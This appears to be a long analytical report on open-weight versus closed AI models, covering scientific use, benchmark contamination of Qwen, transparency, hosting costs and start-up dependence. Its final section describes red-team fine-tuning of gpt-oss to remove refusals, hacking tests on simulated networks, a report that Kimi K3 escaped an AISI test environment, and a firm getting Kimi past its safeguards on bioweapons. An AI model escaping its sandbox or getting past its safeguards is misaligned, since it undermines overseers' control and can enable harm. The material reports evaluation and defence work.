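The 40 per cent of papers that used a single family of models are the more useful guide to what researchers prefer. Papers that compare several families reveal little about this, because a comparison needs both open and closed models. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 81 per cent of the single-family papers in 2023 and in 44 per cent in the first half of 2026. By then another 44 per cent used a family that is mostly open-weight, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen.

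For about three-quarters of the single-family papers, Dunivin could find out where the first or last author worked. In this group, the share using open-weight models rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too low, because authors' locations were missing for most of the Qwen papers.

Chinese institutions contributed much of the growth. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimates that 37 per cent of their papers used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9 per cent of papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15 and 18.5 per cent. Researchers in China therefore favoured Chinese models rather than open models in general, and Dunivin concludes that science has not turned broadly towards openness.

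That conclusion is about motives, but the benefits depend less on why researchers choose a model. A chemist who picks Qwen because it is cheap and good at Chinese still produces an experiment that others can repeat. OpenAI began blocking API requests from mainland China in 2024, so open weights may also have helped people it had blocked. But Dunivin counted model families, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's API-only versions of Qwen would probably count as open-weight too.

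In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cover a longer period and every kind of large pretrained model, including those that analyse images. They examined 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 models released by 2024, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted were open. Scientists retrained or otherwise customised open models in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for closed models.

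However, use of closed models grew faster from 2020 to 2023, by 423 per cent a year from a very small base, compared with 24 per cent a year for open models. Much of the growth came from very large language models, which few universities can run themselves.

Most scientists used models far smaller and older than those at the frontier. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, and in every field the typical model was at least three years old. Trišović and colleagues suspect that relying on such models holds scientists back, because papers using a model ten times larger received 1.2 times as many citations. But funding may explain some of that difference, since well-funded laboratories can afford larger models and may attract more citations anyway. If small, old models are enough for most scientific work, most of it would continue even if companies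 stopped publishing frontier weights.

### What researchers built on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen

Evidence of what researchers discovered with a particular release is mostly anecdotal. The number of models derived from a release doesn't measure discoveries, since many of the 170,000 that developers have derived from Qwen are only compressed copies.

DeepSeek-R1 is probably the best-known case. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with its weights and an account of the training method, but without the training data, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. Within days, Hugging Face staff started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. In DeepSeek's training method, a model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. University groups could try this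 on small models, and many chose Qwen.

A few months later, Shao and colleagues tested how much the rewards contributed. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), they trained a small Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help Llama or OLMo. Other groups had tested their training methods only on Qwen, so some of the progress they reported may have come from something peculiar to Qwen models.

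Wu and colleagues offered an explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave the Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each question in the same test, and it completed the rest word for word 55 per cent of the time. A Llama model did so 4 per cent of the time. Qwen could not do this for any problem written after its release, so it had probably seen the test during training.

This episode resembles the open science that Merton and Polanyi described. Researchers published a surprising result, and rivals examined the same model and found a better explanation within weeks. None of this would have been possible if Qwen's weights had been private. But so many groups had relied on one company's model that they risked all making the same mistake, and nobody outside Alibaba can confirm what was in the training data.

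### What fully open models add

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes its OLMo models fully open, including their training data. It also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. If an ability appears between two checkpoints, researchers can examine the data used to train the model in that interval. If they suspect the model memorised a test, they can search the training data for the questions. With enough computing power, they can also test whether a particular text caused a behaviour by retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint without that text.

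Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies that outside researchers have done this way:

- A team from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make a model seem to have improved more than it has.
- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities studied demographic bias in medical uses, and whether a model's knowledge really ends on the date it gives.
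- Scientists at three American institutions, including the MD Anderson Cancer Center, searched the training data to investigate how models reason about the names of drugs.

The finding about paraphrases matters for safety as well as for model rankings, because a developer that deletes only exact copies of test questions may still overestimate how well a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in every case. This is clearly true of claims about training data, but researchers can study much medical bias with weights alone. Ai2 also chose the examples itself, and they don't show how often researchers use the data.

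OLMo is a limited stand-in for more powerful models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and some behaviours appear only in larger models. Researchers can establish a cause in OLMo and then look for signs of it in Kimi, but they cannot trace that cause through Kimi's training data.

### Signs that companies disclose less

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal the sources of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

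The fall exaggerates how much less transparent companies became, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But six companies also scored in 2024 lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), and some had stopped publishing information they used to share. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

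Publishing weights does not make a company transparent about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models were open-weight, averaged 30 points for transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagships were closed, averaged about 40. But IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, information that would settle the question about Qwen.

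Evidence about what companies let their scientists publish comes mainly from journalists' sources. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that leading firms were asking staff to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. A year later, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had become stricter in vetting papers. It could hold back "strategic" papers for six months. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google scientists published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design.

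A six-month delay harms science less than permanent secrecy would, but selective publication may do more damage than a delay. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models in a poor light, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. If companies publish mainly flattering results, readers will think the models are better than they are. According to *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz's blog post about the report, DeepMind replied that its rules help researchers learn early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

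Someone who tests an open-weight model on their own computer can publish the results without anyone's approval. By contrast, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators publish, because they worried about trade secrets (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, although the company says evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI usually removes confidential information. It also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on how its agents had disrupted Hugging Face, though the researchers said their main findings survived.

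### What closed laboratories contribute

Closed laboratories still produce some of the most influential research. In a preprint that other scientists have not yet reviewed, a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University examined 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion. More than half had never led a published paper, but OpenAI received 39 per cent of the companies' citations, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Citations build up over years, so much of OpenAI's share probably comes from papers it published when it was more open.

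Companies with closed models sometimes do their research on open ones. In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic described "persona vectors", which are directions inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. They showed that these vectors could be used to flag training data likely to make a model worse. The demonstration used small Qwen and Llama models, so outsiders could check the method.

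DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has had more than 2 million users in 190 countries, Sherwood News reports, and it helped two of its creators win a Nobel prize. DeepMind published the model's code and weights, but when it described AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first withheld the code. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the published description to build a comparable model, Boltz-1, and released it with its training data. They could do this because the paper explained the method and a university could afford the training. Developers of frontier language models rarely explain their methods in this way, and training one usually costs more than a university can afford.

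## What small developers can run, at what price and on what terms

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but running it takes about twenty data-centre chips. Small developers therefore usually pay a hosting company to run the larger open models. How much they gain from open weights depends on what the hosts charge, how well the models work and whether companies keep releasing new ones.

### How much memory a model needs

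A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the fast memory of one chip, or of several chips working together. The space they take up is:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Weights often take two bytes each, and compression can cut this to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. According to Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as does its successor, K3.1 Pro. At half a byte each, either model's weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Many data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes eighteen of them.

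| Model | Weights | Size at half a byte per weight | Hardware for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB chip |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 117.5 GB | Two 80 GB chips |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB chips |

In practice K3 needs a little more memory, about 1,560 gigabytes according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips. The compressed format stores an extra number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to roughly 1,490 gigabytes. The rest is probably because Moonshot stored some parts of the model more precisely. Holding 1,560 gigabytes takes twenty chips, but servers usually hold eight, so a host would probably use 24. Six of the newer 288-gigabyte chips would be enough.

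For each user, the software also needs working memory to store numbers about the text so far, which can reach a million tokens in K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses a method related to Gated Delta Networks, the academic design that Lambert traced into Chinese models. These layers keep a fixed-size summary however long the text gets, so most of the growth in working memory comes from the other 24.

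K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 per cent, for any one token, so each answer takes much less computation than if it used them all. But the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to stay in memory.

A model of around 30 billion weights runs comfortably on a gaming computer. Such models are better than their size suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025, scored 144.7. Benchmarks probably overstate the Qwen model's ability, but a developer with one consumer graphics card can at least do work that recently needed a data centre.

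A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, can use both Claude Opus 4.6 and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. He sometimes chooses the Qwen model because he has to supervise it closely, so he still understands his own code while the model does the boring parts.

### Why most small developers rent

If an 80-gigabyte chip rents for $2 an hour, a cluster of 24 costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, even when nobody is using it. A start-up that needs 100 million tokens a month would pay $350 per million, while a host that sells 10 billion a month from the same cluster would pay $3.50.

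Sharing also gets more work out of each chip. A chip often takes longer to fetch a model's weights from memory than to do the arithmetic that follows, but once it has fetched them, it can use them for many customers' requests at the same time. A single small firm rarely has enough requests to use the chips fully.

Joshua Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models differ from open-source software because someone has to pay for computing, further training, deployment and oversight before the public gets much use from the weights. Few organisations can afford this, so Tan and colleagues want public institutions to run open models as a service, much as Konwinski wants a publicly funded institution to do frontier research.

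For now, commercial hosts do most of the work of running open-weight models. They all download the same file, so none can charge extra for having a better model. If one charges $6 for a million tokens that cost $3.50 to produce, a competitor can charge $5 and still make a profit. Competition should therefore push the price towards the cost of running the model, with nothing added for training it.

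Soon after Kimi K3's release, Willison found seven hosts, most of which charged the same price for input. This is somewhat less price competition than the theory predicts. Moonshot's licence condition for large hosts may be one reason, since a host that has to pay a fee may pass part of it on to small developers.

Bugs can make an open model perform slightly worse on one host than on another, according to *How far behind are open models*, and the difference is hard to detect. A developer can compare hosts by giving each the same questions.

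Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to a congressional report that Tom Uren (2026) describes in Lawfare. But the cost of a finished task also includes fixing the model's failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task costs 3 cents on an open model and 90 cents on a closed one, and that each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to fix. If the open model fails on an extra 10 per cent of tasks, its cost rises to 53 cents a task, which is still cheaper than the closed model. If it fails on an extra 20 per cent, its cost rises to $1.03 and the closed model is cheaper.

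The best policy may be to use both frontier models and smaller, specialised ones. The July letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), recommends keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using the smaller ones elsewhere, which is consistent with the price arithmetic.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

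For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysis took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, the analysis recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results. An open model that beat a closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations counted as having caught up.

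That test was generous, and when Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April, so by the stricter test it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old and scored 153.5. But the margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the two models may be equally capable.

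The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

*How far behind are open models* compares how far open models lag closed ones on public and private benchmarks. The researchers, who run one of the benchmarks, divided each of 17 tests into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each step and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. They found lags of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and the gap had been growing since R1.

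Open developers may have trained on public benchmark questions, as Alibaba seems to have done with Qwen. But some private results may exaggerate open models' lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside hosts, where a model may not work at its best. The developers of some closed models also had access to questions from two of the private benchmarks.

Other measurements fall within this range or just below it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's estimate of about three months is the most recent, but *How far behind are open models* gives good reason to expect a longer lag on work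 that doesn't resemble a public test.

A long lag between closed and open models doesn't matter for every task. If a clinic wants software to turn dictated notes into letters, and closed models could do this a year ago, an open model can probably do it now, and the clinic would gain little from a better one. The lag hurts developers of products that need the most capable model to compete, such as tools that write large programs unsupervised.

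### What the usage figures count

Uren writes that 60 per cent of the tokens Americans requested through the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the congressional report, such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since OpenRouter has no record of what firms run on their own computers.

The data also leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company, which could make open models look more popular than they are. Suppose Americans use 100 trillion tokens in a month, of which 10 trillion go through marketplaces, and open models account for 6 trillion of those, or 60 per cent. If firms buy another 70 trillion directly from closed developers and run 20 trillion on their own copies of open models, the open share of all use is 26 per cent. If they instead buy 20 trillion directly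 and run 70 trillion on their own copies, it is 76 per cent.

Shares of tokens also differ from shares of spending, so closed developers can lose most of the traffic on a marketplace and still keep nearly all the revenue. If closed models cost ten times as much per token as open ones, open models with 60 per cent of the tokens would take 13 per cent of the spending. If closed models cost thirty times as much, open models would take 5 per cent.

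Downloads are an even rougher guide, because one company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while a host may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026).

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The best-documented cases come from the congressional report, which the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published in November after a seven-month investigation. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

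Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", Uren reports.

DoorDash has approved and used several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It treats their inputs and outputs as untrustworthy, checks the model files for tampering, and accepts only secure file formats. Uren found these precautions reassuring. He thought the committees were vague about the dangers of the models themselves, because their warning that ordinary tests might not detect some risks applies to any AI system.

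According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a current commercial agreement with one. Supporters of open weights promise customers that they can use models without paying the developer or signing a contract with it. This worries Dean Ball, because the companies that trained the models earned nothing from two large users.

Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Of the three, Anysphere most resembles the start-up in the argument for open weights, because it turned another company's free model into its main product. But it was hardly a small developer by then, and much of its value came from its customers and software.

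The committees chose these companies as illustrations and did not claim they were typical. All three can afford engineers who test models, retrain them and check them for security problems. A five-person firm may be able to download the same model, but it will have to rely on its hosting provider for much of that work.

### The start-ups' letter

On 22 July 2026, the Little Tech Association, a new group representing about 200 companies, wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department after reports that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Its members include the email provider Proton and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The association calls such a restriction a tax on intelligence and argues that it would raise costs for American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept using the same models. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes the letter in detail.

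The letter lists rural hospitals, factories and teams that respond to cyberattacks as examples of organisations that need to keep patient records, passwords or other data on their own machines.

The association wants American developers to remain free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. It would accept stricter rules for models controlled from hostile countries when government systems or critical infrastructure use them. But it says neither fine-tuning a public model nor hosting it in the United States should by itself trigger those rules.

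The letter also gives the only figure specific to small firms. In a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live products on open-weight models, usually through American hosts or on their own hardware. Exame notes that nobody has checked this independently. Founders who depend on open models had more reason to answer, and companies backed by Y Combinator are better funded and more technical than most small developers. The survey is still good evidence that many start-ups have gone beyond experimenting with these models.

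Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that one association member, Suhail Doshi, told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies shut down immediately and that this would be great for Anthropic. His prediction of shutdowns seems exaggerated. Start-ups could switch to American open models or pay for closed ones, and many would survive with higher costs or a worse product. The firms most at risk would be those whose customers pay too little to cover a closed model's price. According to 中财网, the start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's V4. It could presumably switch back if it could afford to.

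Politico's sources said senior officials had discussed the issue but had not seriously considered an outright ban. The White House gave no clear answer at the time.

### When a supplier withdraws access

Developers who rely on a closed model can lose access to it through no fault of their own. Claude Fable 5 was the highest-scoring closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it was suspended in June 2026. Anthropic now sells a successor, but a start-up that had just built a product around Fable 5 would have had to switch models immediately or stop serving customers.

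In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after Cursor's sale to SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. That gave Cursor's users, who had done nothing to cause the dispute, about eleven weeks' notice. This is enough to change a setting and test the result, but it may not be enough to rebuild features that depended on one model's behaviour.

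Moonshot could not have done the same with Kimi K2.5, because Anysphere already had the weights. Composer 2 would have kept working regardless of Moonshot's opinion of SpaceX. A developer that rents an open model is almost as safe if more than one host offers it.

But Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out the Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reports. Open weights protect a company if the developer changes its mind, but not if the law changes or the company's own customers refuse to buy anything built on a Chinese model. The day the start-ups sent their letter, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not responded, according to Exame. Even if he is wrong, companies choosing a model now have to consider that a government might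 later object to how it was trained.

SpaceX can offer Cursor its own Grok models as a replacement. A small company would have to find one on the open market.

### Depending on a few suppliers

Developers looking for a model to download now usually start with a Chinese one, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how this lead could sustain itself. Low prices attract users, their experience helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users.

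The House committees believe that Beijing wants other countries to depend on Chinese models. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. They also say that leading developers are losing a lot of money, that state funds and subsidised computing help support them, and that the terms are already becoming less generous. New licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

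Moonshot has tightened its terms. Epoch AI classes the weights of Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, as unrestricted. K3 followed within months, with conditions for large hosts.

The committees draw a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it, along with equipment from ZTE, another Chinese company. They point out that a model can be harder to trace than a radio mast, because companies rename it and build it into other products.

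The Huawei comparison works less well for prices. Moonshot can raise the price of its own API, but it can't raise what an American host charges for a copy of K2.6, and the host's electricity and chips don't depend on Chinese subsidies. The subsidies helped pay for training, which is already finished. If they ended, existing users would therefore lose less than the comparison suggests. The main loss would be the models that Chinese developers had not yet released.

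That loss would grow with time. If open releases stopped today with the best open model four months behind the best closed one, the gap would be sixteen months in a year's time, assuming that closed models kept improving at the same rate. The clinic that uses a model for dictated letters might hardly notice, but a start-up that sells coding software would soon have to pay for a closed model, in a market with less competition to hold down the price.

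A developer can prepare for this by keeping copies of the weights, testing its product on more than one family of models, and storing its fine-tuning data so that it can train a replacement. A small team may not have time to do this. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work.

The supply of open-weight models may also become less Chinese. When the committees reported in November 2026, they found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and Uren agreed that those from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab were not as good. Less than two weeks later, Amazon released Ergo, which scores only a little below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo gives small developers their first strong American alternative in months, but Amazon, which sells cloud computing, could lose interest in open weights if they stop bringing it customers.

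## Tests and incident records on misuse and defence

A criminal who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same file as a start-up. Researchers can test some of what the model adds to a criminal's abilities by giving models to volunteers or running them against simulated computer networks. Charities, security firms and AI companies also keep records of misuse. Unlike the tests, these records cover real harm, but they miss much of it.

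### A laboratory trial with novices

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy.

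The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no chatbots. Neither group received any instruction beyond safety training and a session on using AI. Participants had a goal for each task, a well-equipped laboratory, a list of supplies that included useless ones, and unlimited attempts. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

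Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that the models cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6, which would raise 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

On the task of keeping a line of cells growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in seventeen. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a gap that chance would produce about one time in forty. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner and was ahead at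 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped novices a little and very probably did not transform what they could do.

Participants' chats with the models suggest why. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences they often got the sequences and supplies wrong. People in the AI group ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

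All the models in the trial were closed, but their developers had switched off the safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Participants therefore had access similar to what an open-weight model offers. A Qwen model that runs on a gaming computer now matches the general benchmark score of Anthropic's flagship model from the time of the trial. If general scores are a fair guide to ability in biology, such a model gives a novice limited help.

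That reassurance does not extend to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than anything the participants used. The participants were also beginners working alone, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or about groups who can divide the work and correct one another.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, some of its researchers tried to modify the model as a malicious group would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request, and trained them further in biology and hacking.

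They then gave the biology version written tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and one point higher on that one. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it thinks a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. The retrained model also did worse than o3 at hacking.

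OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also found that an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly expand what people could do with open models in biology.

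The tests of gpt-oss did not include retraining the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models. If so, gpt-oss added less to what attackers could do than the tests suggested. Written tests may also exaggerate the danger of every model, because most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study did not complete the practical work even with good written answers.

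OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that nobody outside the company oversaw the process. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported attacking it in this way before release.

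OpenAI stated what kind of attacker it had in mind. Zhang finds that developers often don't, which makes their results hard to compare. The same model might be harmless when a lone beginner uses it for a week but dangerous when a funded team uses it for a year. Zhang wants testers to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin.

### Open models on hacking tests

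Computer attacks are easier to test realistically than biological ones, since a simulated network behaves much like a real one and nobody gets hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

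AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst with no security training might manage to ones that required about ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 computers and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Time between releases |
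|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the lag has shortened. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for general ability. But models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched a model from before those advances. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict how soon open models will catch up with the two closed models.

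The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Each would get less far, but that may be enough if the attacker is looking for the most careless of many possible victims.

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply better to small, poorly defended companies than to banks. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

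AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, someone using K3 who already had a foothold in ten such networks would have a 65 per cent chance of taking over at least one.

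The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the American models turned about 20 of the 41 flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which can run any program on the victim's computer, while K3 did so for none.

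CAISI calls these results preliminary, and they rest on few tests. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical difference for a criminal is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, because he gains little from a more capable model that refuses to help him.

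Private firms have tested Kimi's safeguards too. The security company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from one of AISI's test environments, according to Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Another company, Mindgard, got Kimi K2.6 and a version of K3 to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, but did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and talking to Mindgard. Mindgard's test is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it does not measure how much a user would gain by getting past them.

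### Safeguards meant to survive release

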